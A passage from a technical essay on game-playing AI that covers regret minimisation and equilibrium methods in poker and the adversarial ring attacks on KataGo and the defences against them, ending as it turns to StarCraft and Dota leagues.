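Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain this with a small game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails, and only its holder sees the result. The holder can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 on average if it is heads and costs $0.50 if it is tails. If the holder plays on instead, a second player guesses how the coin landed. The holder loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

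| Guesser's strategy | Holder's best reply | Holder's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always heads | Sell heads, play on with tails | $0.75 |
| Always tails | Play on with heads, sell tails | $0.25 |
| Heads 25%, tails 75% | All replies do equally well | $0 |

The guesser should guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%, because always guessing the same side would cost it money. If tails were the valuable side to sell, the right mixture would be 75% heads and 25% tails, even though the guessing stage would be the same. So the guesser can't work out the best strategy from the guessing stage alone. A search like AlphaZero's assumes each position has its own value, so it doesn't carry over directly to games with hidden information.

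In Coin Toss, as in rock-paper-scissors, players who keep switching to the best response cycle through the same strategies. If the guesser always says heads, the holder plays on only with tails. The guesser then switches to tails, the holder starts playing on only with heads, and the guesser goes back to heads. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that simple self-play can produce a maximally exploitable strategy in such games.

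Fictitious play, an old remedy, has each player respond to the average of all the opponent's past strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. But it can take many steps, and with neural networks each step requires a full training run to find a best response.

### Regret matching, worked by hand

Regret minimisation avoids computing best responses. A player's regret for an action is the extra amount the player would have earned by choosing that action in every round so far. In the notation of Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, the regret for action a after T rounds is

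Rᵀ(a) = Σ [vᵗ(a) − Σ σᵗ(b) vᵗ(b)], where the outer sum runs over rounds t = 1 to T and the inner sum over all actions b.

Here vᵗ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, and σᵗ(b) is the probability with which the player chose action b. Regret matching sets the next round's probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets and ignores actions with negative regret.

Suppose two identical copies learn rock-paper-scissors this way, and both start by always playing rock. If we use average results rather than random draws, the copies stay identical and each scores 0 in every round.

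1. Against rock, paper would have earned 1 and scissors −1. The regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors, so both copies switch to paper.
2. Against paper, rock would have earned −1 and scissors 1. The totals become −1, 1 and 0. Only paper has positive regret, so both copies play paper again.
3. The same results give totals of −2, 1 and 1. Both copies now play paper half of the time and scissors half of the time.
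4. Against that mixture, rock would have earned 0, paper −0.5 and scissors 0.5. The totals become −2, 0.5 and 1.5, so in round 5 both copies play paper 25% of the time and scissors 75%.

| After round | Average strategy so far (rock / paper / scissors) | Largest regret divided by rounds | Exploitability of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
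| 3 | 33% / 67% / 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 25% / 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The current strategy keeps cycling through the three moves. By round 6 the copies play only scissors, which is as exploitable as the rock they started with. The average strategy improves because it includes all the earlier stages. It doesn't improve in every round, as round 4 shows, but in the long run it approaches playing each move a third of the time.

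The last two columns agree because each copy always scores 0 against the other, so its regret for an action is the total that action would have earned against all the strategies played so far. Dividing that total by the number of rounds gives what the action earns against the average strategy, and the largest of these figures is the exploitability.

The regret after T rounds is at most L√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions and L is the width of the range of payoffs. The average regret is therefore at most L√(|A|/T), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game have an average regret of at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy. Each average strategy then has an exploitability of at most 2ε.

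In rock-paper-scissors, L is 2 and |A| is 3, so after 120,000 rounds the two copies' average strategy is guaranteed to have an exploitability of at most 0.01. This guarantee doesn't depend on which opponents the player met.

### From three moves to a whole game of poker

A complete poker strategy needs a plan for every combination of cards and bets, so there are far too many strategies to store a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead applies regret matching separately at every decision point, which is defined by everything a player can see when they have to act. In each round, it does roughly the following.

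1. Go through the game tree with both players' current strategies.
2. At each decision point, work out what every available action would earn if the player had tried to get there.
3. Add the results to the regrets and use regret matching to set the probabilities for the next round.
4. Update the average strategy.

The regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets at the decision points, so if all of those regrets shrink, the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

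The second step helps prevent blind spots. Suppose a player responds badly to a strange bet that no sensible opponent makes. In ordinary self-play, the bet might almost never come up, much like contested rings in KataGo's training. A full pass of CFR works out what the bet would earn against the player's actual response, even if the opponent currently never makes it. If the bet is profitable, its regret grows until the opponent starts making it, and the player then learns a better response.

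### Limit hold'em, almost solved

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares five others, which are revealed in stages, with four rounds of betting. The heads-up limit version has only two players, and every bet has a fixed size.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that came so close to an equilibrium in 2015 that the paper calls the game essentially solved. Cepheus used CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regrets to zero so that the program can return to an action as soon as it becomes useful. The calculation took 1,579 passes through the whole game and ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days.

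Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizable. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb.

Bowling and colleagues justify the term "essentially solved" by imagining a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Cepheus would still be ahead by luck about one time in twenty.

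The proof that CFR+ works applies to its average strategy, but Cepheus plays the strategy from the last training iteration, which turned out to be less exploitable. The researchers could safely use a strategy the proof didn't cover because they could measure its exploitability exactly.

Exact measurement also revealed how little match results had shown about earlier programs.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
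| --- | --- | --- |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb from it. Against Cepheus, Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris, but it was almost twice as exploitable because its designers had solved a simplified game in separate parts, with no guarantee that they would fit together.

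Cepheus supports the view that the training target matters, but it differs from KataGo in other ways. It stores separate probabilities for each decision point instead of using a neural network, and it trained on every decision point in the game. Its low exploitability could be due as much to this complete coverage as to its target.

### The same target in a game that is too big

No-limit hold'em helps separate these causes. Players may bet any number of chips they have, which raises the number of decision points from about 10¹⁴ to more than 10¹⁶⁰. Until about 2016, the leading programs instead solved a much smaller game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they treated any other bet as the nearest allowed size, so a bet of $101 might count as $100.

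These programs had the recommended target, and many had come close to an equilibrium of the small game. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested how close the programs were to an equilibrium of the full game. Finding a true best response in no-limit hold'em takes too much computation, so they devised an attacker that needs less, called local best response.

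1. After each of the program's actions, the attacker updates the probability of every hand the program could hold. It can do this exactly because it has access to the program's strategy.
2. For each action it is considering, it calculates the chance that the program will fold at once.
3. It then estimates what the action would earn if nobody bet again for the rest of the hand.
4. It chooses the best action, or folds if none is better than folding.

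The attacker follows the rules of poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. It won the most when it only called during the first two betting rounds and started attacking in the third, as in the results below.

| Program | Attacker's winnings with a few standard bets (mbb) | With 56 bet sizes (mbb) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
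| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −536 | 2,403 |

The first three programs would have lost less than a third as much by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship. Fewer than 24 mbb separated the top three in their matches with one another. Slumbot beat Act1 in direct play, but the attacker won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

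*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes these losses to the way programs translated unfamiliar bets. The figures more strongly support the grouping of hands as the cause. The programs' own plans almost always included the standard bets, so these needed little or no translation, yet the attacker still won thousands of mbb with them. But translation can also cause large losses. Full Cards, which doesn't group hands and has only a few bet sizes in its plan, beat the attacker when both used those sizes and lost heavily when the attacker used others.

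These results are strong evidence that the training target alone doesn't prevent blind spots. The programs were trained to approximate an equilibrium and still had large gaps, because the game they trained on left out distinctions that an opponent could use. Like KataGo's, this is a failure of coverage, but the poker programs' designers deliberately removed situations from the training game, whereas KataGo could have reached its problem situations in training but rarely did.

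### Solving the rest of the hand during play

Later programs reduced the problem by working out a new strategy for the actual cards and bets during the hand. This is harder than searching ahead in chess, because the right strategy depends on which hands the opponent would have played this way.

The simplest approach, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe, is to assume that the opponent has followed the program's own plan so far. In one version of Coin Toss, the plan is for the holder to play on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. A coin that reaches the guessing stage is heads 60% of the time under this plan, so a guesser who trusts it always says heads. A real opponent could respond by playing on only with tails.

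Safe methods give the opponent an imaginary choice to leave this part of the game and take what the best reply to the program's old strategy would have earned. The new strategy must make entering no better for the opponent than leaving, whatever hand they hold, so it can't be more exploitable than the old one.

Unsafe solving often worked well in Brown and Sandholm's experiments, but in one version of a smaller poker game it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb, while a safe method lowered it to 23. A program that assumes its opponent plays as it would may therefore do well in most tests and fail badly in a few, much as self-play programs do.

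In another test, an opponent bet three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the program's plan. The program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb when it treated the bet as a size already in the plan, and 119 mbb when it computed a new strategy for the actual bet.

Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus used this method from the third betting round onwards. In January 2017 it played four top specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em over 20 days and 120,000 hands, and won by 147 mbb a hand. The long match gave the professionals some chance to look for weaknesses, although people can't test a program as systematically as another program trained to attack it.

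DeepStack works out a new strategy before every action instead of storing a plan for the whole game (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). It looks only a few moves ahead and uses neural networks to estimate what each possible hand is worth beyond that point. To train the two main networks, the researchers solved 11 million randomly generated situations. They included combinations of hands that good play would rarely produce, because the solver might need to consider them while computing a strategy. The researchers therefore chose the range of situations DeepStack learned from, whereas AlphaZero learns from whatever positions arise when it plays against itself.

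DeepStack beat a group of 33 professionals by 492 mbb a hand over 44,852 hands. Eleven of them completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those eleven by a statistically significant margin. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) points out that these players were not among the elite and that DeepStack never beat the best earlier programs.

Local best response couldn't exploit DeepStack in any of the settings tested, and lost to it by more than 350 mbb a hand. This contrasts sharply with the earlier programs' results, but DeepStack could still have a serious weakness, because the attack can miss weaknesses. When Full Cards and its attacker used only the standard bets, local best response lost 536 mbb a hand, although a true best response would have won 90.

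DeepStack's theoretical guarantee doesn't settle the matter either. Moravčík and colleagues prove that its exploitability would be less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the largest error in the networks' estimates, T is the number of CFR rounds before each action, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. To act quickly enough, the program considers only a few bet sizes, which breaks the conditions of the proof. The bound also requires the networks to be accurate wherever the solver uses them, so a blind spot in a network could still make DeepStack exploitable. Training an adversarial policy against a frozen copy of DeepStack, as researchers did with KataGo, would be a stronger test.

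### Whether special equilibrium methods are necessary

Researchers can still measure exploitability exactly in smaller games, and recent results there weaken the case for methods derived from game theory. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds for each of five games with 6 to 27 million decision points. One is a form of liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

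They used these games to test policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they earn more than expected. Many researchers believed that such methods were unsuitable for games with hidden information because simple versions go round in circles. But the common versions have two features that may prevent this. They reward the learner for keeping some randomness in its choices, and they limit how far the strategy can change in one step. One method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next strategy π to maximise

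E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The first term is the expected payoff. The second penalises moving away from a fixed reference strategy ρ, such as choosing at random, and the third penalises moving away from the current strategy πₜ. Both penalties use KL, which measures how different two strategies are, and α and η set their strength. In rock-paper-scissors, the penalties would discourage a learner from jumping from all rock to all paper.

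Across 7,000 training runs, the three general policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. Methods based on fictitious play, CFR and equilibria between past strategies didn't outperform them in any of the five games. Neither did R-NaD, the method behind a strong program for the board game Stratego.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Four of the games are fairly similar, they tested only one version of each game-theoretic method, and all the methods might have improved with more than 10 million training steps. The policy-gradient methods also used a larger reward for randomness than is usual in single-player problems, so the results don't support self-play that trains only to beat its latest copy. They suggest that a modest change to the training target can be enough, even if the learner still plays against itself.

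Some theory supports this. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach an equilibrium of imperfect-information games through self-play. The guarantee is weaker than CFR's in one respect, because the equilibrium is that of a modified game with an extra term in the payoffs. The guarantee also applies to the best strategy reached during training, which someone still has to identify.

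Exact exploitability is useful even when researchers don't train programs to minimize it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to evaluate programs because a test against fixed opponents can reward a brittle program that happens to exploit their mistakes. No one can yet compute exact exploitability for no-limit hold'em, Go or chess.

### More than two players

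The link between regret and safety also depends on having only two players. It fails, for example, in a three-player game where each player picks heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays, but otherwise the odd one out pays $1 to each of the others.

Everyone picking heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone picking tails, since anyone who switched alone would lose $2. If one player picks heads under the first equilibrium while the other two pick tails under the second, the player who picked heads loses $2 every round despite playing an equilibrium strategy.

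Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If all three players do so, they break even on average, and this is also an equilibrium. But if two of them agree to pick heads every time, the third is the odd one out in half of the rounds and loses an average of $1 per round. No strategy can guarantee the third player a smaller loss, because the other two can always agree on the side that player picks less often.

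In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's later program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. The win is evidence that Pluribus is strong against people playing normally, but the two-player theorem doesn't guarantee that it has low exploitability in this game. An opponent could deliberately lose money to help another, or two opponents could share information about their cards.

### When the game itself changes

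An equilibrium strategy is safe only in the game it was computed for. Two sets of experiments from 2026 test what happens when a player loses some of its legal actions.

In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) studied self-play in Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which two players each put in one chip and receive one of three cards. Halfway through training, one player lost the ability to bet or call. It then had to fold to every bet, and its average result fell from −0.04 to −0.93 chips a hand. When the player could no longer open with a bet but could still choose whether to call, its result fell only to −0.07. Kujur concludes that self-play collapses when a player has no real choices left, and that keeping even one choice can prevent this.

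The new rules explain the collapse, because an opponent who always bets wins one chip every hand from a player who must fold. The opponent in this experiment acted at random 15% of the time, so it failed to bet in about 7.5% of hands, and those hands break even on average. The expected result is therefore −0.925 chips a hand, almost exactly what Kujur observed. The learning worked correctly, but the game was nearly hopeless for the restricted player. When both players kept a fixed equilibrium strategy from the original game, the restricted player lost only 0.22 chips a hand, because its opponent didn't adapt to exploit the restriction.

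The finding about a single remaining choice may also be partly specific to Kuhn poker. In one of the game's equilibria, the first player never opens with a bet, so losing that option does not worsen the player's expected result under perfect play. Losing a more important option could do much more harm, even if other choices remained.

Kujur's other paper, *When Actions Disappear* (2026), trained an attacker to choose which of its victim's actions to remove. The largest test used a 40-card version of Leduc poker, a small poker game, with 5,531 decision points for the victim. The victim's average result fell from −0.09 to −3.00 units a hand under attack, but only to −0.63 when actions were removed at random. In the standard six-card game, the attacker still did about twice as much damage as random removal when both removed actions at the same number of decision points. A program that combined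 best responses with an average strategy, as fictitious play does, also lost heavily in a ten-card version.

These failures aren't blind spots in the sense used for Go, because no opponent could cause them by legal moves. Some of the loss was unavoidable, since a player with fewer options may do worse even with perfect play. To separate avoidable from unavoidable losses, researchers would have to solve each reduced game and compare the victim's result with the best one possible. A strategy computed in advance for the full game couldn't adjust to missing actions, but a program that works out its strategy during play might prevent some of the avoidable loss if it knew which actions were missing.

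## Whether more search, more strength or training against attackers removes blind spots

Poker programs became much harder to exploit once they could work out a new strategy during the hand. A Go program does something similar when it searches before a move, so a longer search might correct its network's errors. A stronger network might no longer make those errors, and training the program against the attackers that beat it might also remove them. All three approaches have been tried with KataGo over several years.

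### Which errors search corrects

Extra search helped the 2022 version of KataGo surprisingly little. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained to capture rings won 97% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% when KataGo had ten million, about 78,000 times the 128 visits that are enough for superhuman play.

Over that range, the attacker's odds of winning fell from 36:1 to about 2.6:1, so each doubling of KataGo's search cut them by about a fifth. At that rate, KataGo would need roughly 160 million visits a move to win half its games against an opponent that amateurs can beat. This extrapolates from only two results, so the true figure could be very different.

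Search helps so little here because it can correct the value network only if some lines reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. KataGo often predicts a win with high confidence until one move before it loses the ring, so those lines may have to extend almost to the capture.

Looking that far ahead takes a great deal of computation. If a search considers just two moves at every turn and follows every line to the same depth, each extra move doubles the number of positions. Such a search can look 11 moves ahead with 4,096 visits, 15 with 65,536 and 22 with ten million. The project page *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which a later version of KataGo used 65,536 visits a move. KataGo's ring was already lost at move 193, but the attacker didn't capture it until move 231, 38 moves later.

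A real search looks much further ahead along the lines that the network rates highly. But if the network rates the ring as safe, KataGo plays elsewhere in most of those lines. The search also averages the values it finds, so a few losing lines make little difference at first. If 1% of visits reach a position that the network rates as lost and the rest give KataGo a 99% chance of winning, the average is still about 98%.

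Search helps much more when a mistake is punished soon after it is made. A few dozen visits were enough to stop the attack that tricked KataGo into passing too early. Tseng and colleagues later trained an attacker that gets KataGo to build a ring out of bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These joints are normally very secure because if the opponent plays in the gap, the defender can connect through the remaining space. In one game, the attacker threatened to split several joints, and KataGo used up the ring's liberties by repeatedly connecting them. KataGo made the fatal mistake at move 222 and lost the whole ring at move 223.

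This attacker won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. At 512 visits, KataGo presumably missed such a short refutation because its network rated the capturing move so unlikely that the search hardly examined it.

The time until the capture is an imperfect guide, though. Another attacker begins by passing several times, and in one of its games KataGo's ring was doomed shortly after move 232 but stayed on the board until move 341. Even so, this attacker's win rate fell from 91.5% when KataGo used 512 visits to 5% when it used 4,096. An attacker can delay a capture that KataGo can no longer prevent, so the important measure is probably how soon after the mistake the network's evaluation would show that the ring is lost. Researchers could check this by running the value network on every position between the last saving move and the capture.

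Tseng and colleagues also compared these results with how much extra search helps KataGo against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat the copy, even though the copy is far better at Go.

### Whether stronger networks outgrow the flaw

KataGo's general improvement did not remove its weakness with rings. David Wu writes in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that players first noticed the weakness around 2020 or 2021. He tested other programs at the time, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and they misjudged rings in the same way. KataGo kept getting stronger after that, but Wang and colleagues' attack still worked against its strongest network of 2022.

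Tseng and colleagues trained a later attacker against a series of KataGo networks from August to December 2023. Its win rate fell sharply after Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training in February 2024. Until then, it could beat every network of the same design from March 2023 onwards, so nearly a year of general improvement had not stopped the attack.

The coverage explanation predicts this, but it isn't a clean test of whether strength protects a program, because all of these networks had already trained on some rings. Researchers could take several published networks from before December 2022, when Wu first added rings, and attack each with the same amount of computation. If strength does protect a program, the attacks should do worse against the later, stronger networks.

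### Shin Jinseo's match

Shin Jinseo beat KataGo in July 2026, seemingly through ordinary good play rather than another attack. Playing with a two-stone head start, he lost the first game after KataGo made some unexpected early moves, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5 (이, 2026, *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*).

His plan was to protect the lead the stones gave him. In the second game, according to 羊城晚报, he chose a long standard opening sequence because it would use up space and leave KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided fights and built territory steadily along the top and in the centre. 羊城晚报 explains that when KataGo starts a fight, it has almost certainly calculated how to continue, so people do better to avoid fights and keep their lead.

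These are sensible tactics for anyone with a head start against a stronger player. The margins also suggest that no exploit was used, because most of the ring attacker's sample wins were by more than 100 points. No report of the match mentions a ring.

The margins even suggest that KataGo outplayed Shin in the games he won. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts his lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning, while 羊城晚报 put the value of his two handicap stones at about 17. KataGo therefore gained roughly 13 points on him during the second game and 6 during the third. These gains exaggerate the difference between them, because a player who is ahead can give up points for safety. The 99% figure presumably applies only if both sides play equally well from then on, which would explain how Shin could lose the first game with the same head start.

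Besides its 20-second limit, KataGo was restricted to four RTX 3090 graphics cards and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. But 观察者网 cites Korean press reports that KataGo had dominated professionals at this handicap and that most experts did not expect Shin to win. The result is good evidence that the gap between KataGo and the best human is smaller than many people thought.

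Shin's series win, reported in PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, is almost no evidence of KataGo's blind spots. The article credits Shin with a first that arguably belongs to Kellin Pelrine, whose series win Choi had reported three years earlier in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. Pelrine could win with the ring trick even after giving the program nine stones, whereas Shin received two stones and still lost a game.

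### Starting games from ring positions

Wu made the first serious attempt to remove the weakness by adding ring positions to KataGo's training. In early 2023, he reported in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the latest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions only a few moves before the capture. He expected the learning to "propagate backward" over successive networks.

In self-play, the network first learns to recognise a lost ring just before the capture, because the final result soon confirms the loss. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then reach positions that the network judges correctly, so KataGo starts to choose better moves from those earlier positions, and the next network learns from those games. With each round, the network recognises a lost ring a little earlier.

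By May 2023, KataGo had mostly learned to beat the original attacker, winning 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to the project page *Early adversarial training*. But after researchers trained the attacker further against this network, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 when it used 100,000. The attacker still captured rings, but now built them in the middle of one side of the board rather than in a corner.

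Another attacker won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, with nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that Wu's training had left the attacker fewer shapes to use. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attacker and the gift attacker to the training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits.

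Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the May 2024 network, starting from the attacker of May 2023. It used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, as they report in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The extra training took 293 days on one V100 chip, or 0.7% of the computation used to train the network it beat. The attacker's win rate was still rising when they stopped.

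### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Each new set of positions left out other kinds of ring, so Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process and repeat it until the attacker found no new attacks.

1. They started with the KataGo network of 2022 and the original ring attacker.
2. They trained KataGo on a mixture of games, with 18% against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against the attacker stopped improving.
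3. They froze the improved KataGo and trained the attacker against it until the attacker won most games at a chosen amount of search or reached the limit on computation.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until they had done nine rounds. KataGo never trained against the ninth attacker, which served as a test.

This gave KataGo far more practice against attacks than Wu's positions had, and nobody had to design the positions by hand. But more practice against an attacker leaves less for normal Go. In trials, KataGo often became much weaker in normal play when self-play supplied 80% or less of its training data, and learned to resist the attacker more slowly when the share was 95% or more. The researchers settled on 90%. KataGo learns only from its own moves, so a self-play game gives twice as much data as a game against the attacker, and self-play needs to make up only 82% of the games to supply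 about 90% of the data.

In every round, KataGo with 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, so it was not forgetting old defenses as it learned new ones. However, it rarely reached 100%, and it stayed vulnerable when it used only a few visits.

The ninth attacker won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had never trained against more than 512 visits. The researchers also trained two attackers that played no part in the nine rounds, one that used bamboo joints and one that began by passing. Both did well at 512 visits but won only 4% and 5% of their games at 4,096.

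All of these attackers captured rings. One got KataGo to build a ring with an eye, another put a very large group inside the ring, and the ninth used a small diamond of four stones. The attacker with the bamboo joints started from an early version that did not use rings, but still ended up using them. A person who knows how to defend against one variation can almost certainly defend against the rest, but KataGo's network apparently had to learn each of them more or less separately.

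The training also made KataGo weaker in normal play. With 4,096 visits on each side, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final version, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

### Whether attacks have become more expensive

The more optimistic reading of these results is that the defences work by increasing the computation needed for an attack. Every attacker below exploits rings, and the computation given for each includes all the earlier training it built on.

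| KataGo version | Defence | Attacker's training as a share of KataGo's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | With more search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | None | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Ring positions | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Ring positions | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Ring positions, including some from new attackers | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
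| After nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 26% (ninth attacker) | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 5% (bamboo joints) | 4% | |
| After nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 9% (passing at the start) | 5% | |

The defended versions lost less often, with far less search than the ten million visits in the first row. The last two rows give the best evidence for the optimistic reading. An outsider attacking the final KataGo would not have the earlier attackers from the nine rounds to build on, and two attempts without them failed when KataGo searched for a long time. The ninth attacker succeeded, but its total training took 7,337 days on one V100, compared with 2,223 for the original attacker.

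Most of that increase is training that the ninth attacker inherited. Its own round of training took 1,005 days, or about 3.6% of the computation used to train the KataGo version it beat. Attacking the versions trained on ring positions has not required a steadily rising share of computation either, since the 2024 attacker needed a slightly smaller share than the original one. Anyone who already has an attacker can adapt it with fairly little computation.

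The failed attempts are also only weak evidence that the final KataGo is safe at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues' original attacker made little progress for a few hundred days of computation before it suddenly found a method that worked against a long search. Three of the attackers in the nine rounds also got stuck. If the researchers had stopped after the fifth, sixth or eighth round, KataGo would have looked much safer than it was, since the ninth attacker later beat those versions even with 4,096 visits.

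The defences make attacks somewhat harder, but the results suggest that they don't remove the blind spot. KataGo learned to resist each attacker it trained against, and then a new attacker found another kind of ring. This failure is odd after so many examples, and it suggests that gaps in the training positions are only part of the problem. If the network had learned a general way to judge rings, it would not have needed separate practice on each variation.

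### Finding attacks more cheaply

Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap, because KataGo needed little compute to learn each defence. Finding the attacks took much more. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 V100 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 spent training KataGo. At the same average per round, a hundred rounds would take about 60,000 GPU-days, almost three times as much as training the original KataGo, and nobody knows whether a hundred would be enough.

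Finding weaknesses with less computation would therefore help defenders, but it would also help attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations a program handles badly without training an opponent. It collects a varied set of these situations, so it might find many kinds of ring where an attacker would settle on one. But unlike an attacker that wins from the normal starting position, it would not show that an opponent can bring those situations about.

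Alternatively, the network could learn more from each example. Tseng and colleagues trained only on rings that their attackers used, and Wu's positions came mostly from known attacks and from players who found new ones. Researchers could attack a network with a type of ring left out of its training, such as rings with an eye. This would help show whether more varied examples are enough or whether developers need a network or training method that generalises better.

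KataGo could also keep learning while an attacker trains against it. The attackers above played huge numbers of games against frozen copies, and a program that learned from its losses would be a harder target. Ordinary updates would not be enough, since one attacker succeeded against networks from nearly a year of KataGo's development. KataGo would have to learn from the attacks themselves, but learning from every opponent could let attackers teach it to play badly.

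## Whether the explanations hold in other competitive games

The repeated rounds of attack and defence taught KataGo to beat each attacker but not the next one. Developers of programs that play video games had already tried a larger version of this, with attackers as a permanent part of training. The five explanations came mostly from backgammon, chess, Go and poker, so these video games, and several other games that researchers tackled in 2025 and 2026, are a useful test of them.

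### Training against players that look for faults

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Broad strategies tend to beat one another in a circle. An early attack beats investing everything in growth, which beats heavy early defence, which beats the early attack. The spinning-top view therefore predicts that plain self-play will struggle until the learner is well above the middle of the skill range.

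DeepMind trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, in a league instead. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes three kinds of player in it.

- Main agents are the players that the league exists to improve. They train against themselves and against earlier versions of everyone in the league.
- Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents, so it doesn't matter if they lose to everyone else.
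- League exploiters train against all earlier players, which helps them find faults that the whole league shares.

A more general scheme, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), also adds best responses to a growing population.

1. Start with one player for each side.
2. Play everyone against everyone on the other side, and find an equilibrium of the resulting table. This gives a mixture of players for each side.
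3. Train a new player to beat the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new player to the population and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock first adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next player to join is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new player can beat it. A learner that kept only its latest strategy would have dropped rock as soon as it found paper. But in a large game, each best response is approximate, and the population may need a very large number of players.

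AlphaStar also learned from human games before it joined the league. It reached Grandmaster, the top rank for human players, but did not clearly surpass the best professionals. Its success shows that a league can produce strong play, but not how many blind spots remain, because there is no well-known attempt to train an outside attacker against the finished program.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that it trained against its current version and a changing selection of past ones, and received hand-designed rewards during the game as well as a reward for winning. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, and OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days. It won 99.4% of those 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams.

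OpenAI Five did not learn during the event, so the teams that discovered a weakness could use it again. Its 99.4% win rate is an average over thousands of teams, most of which had found no such weakness, so it is a poor guide to how the program would do against a team that had. The coverage explanation predicts that some teams would find weaknesses, because a program's past versions are unlikely to try everything that thousands of strangers will.

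### A league that still loses to a new attacker

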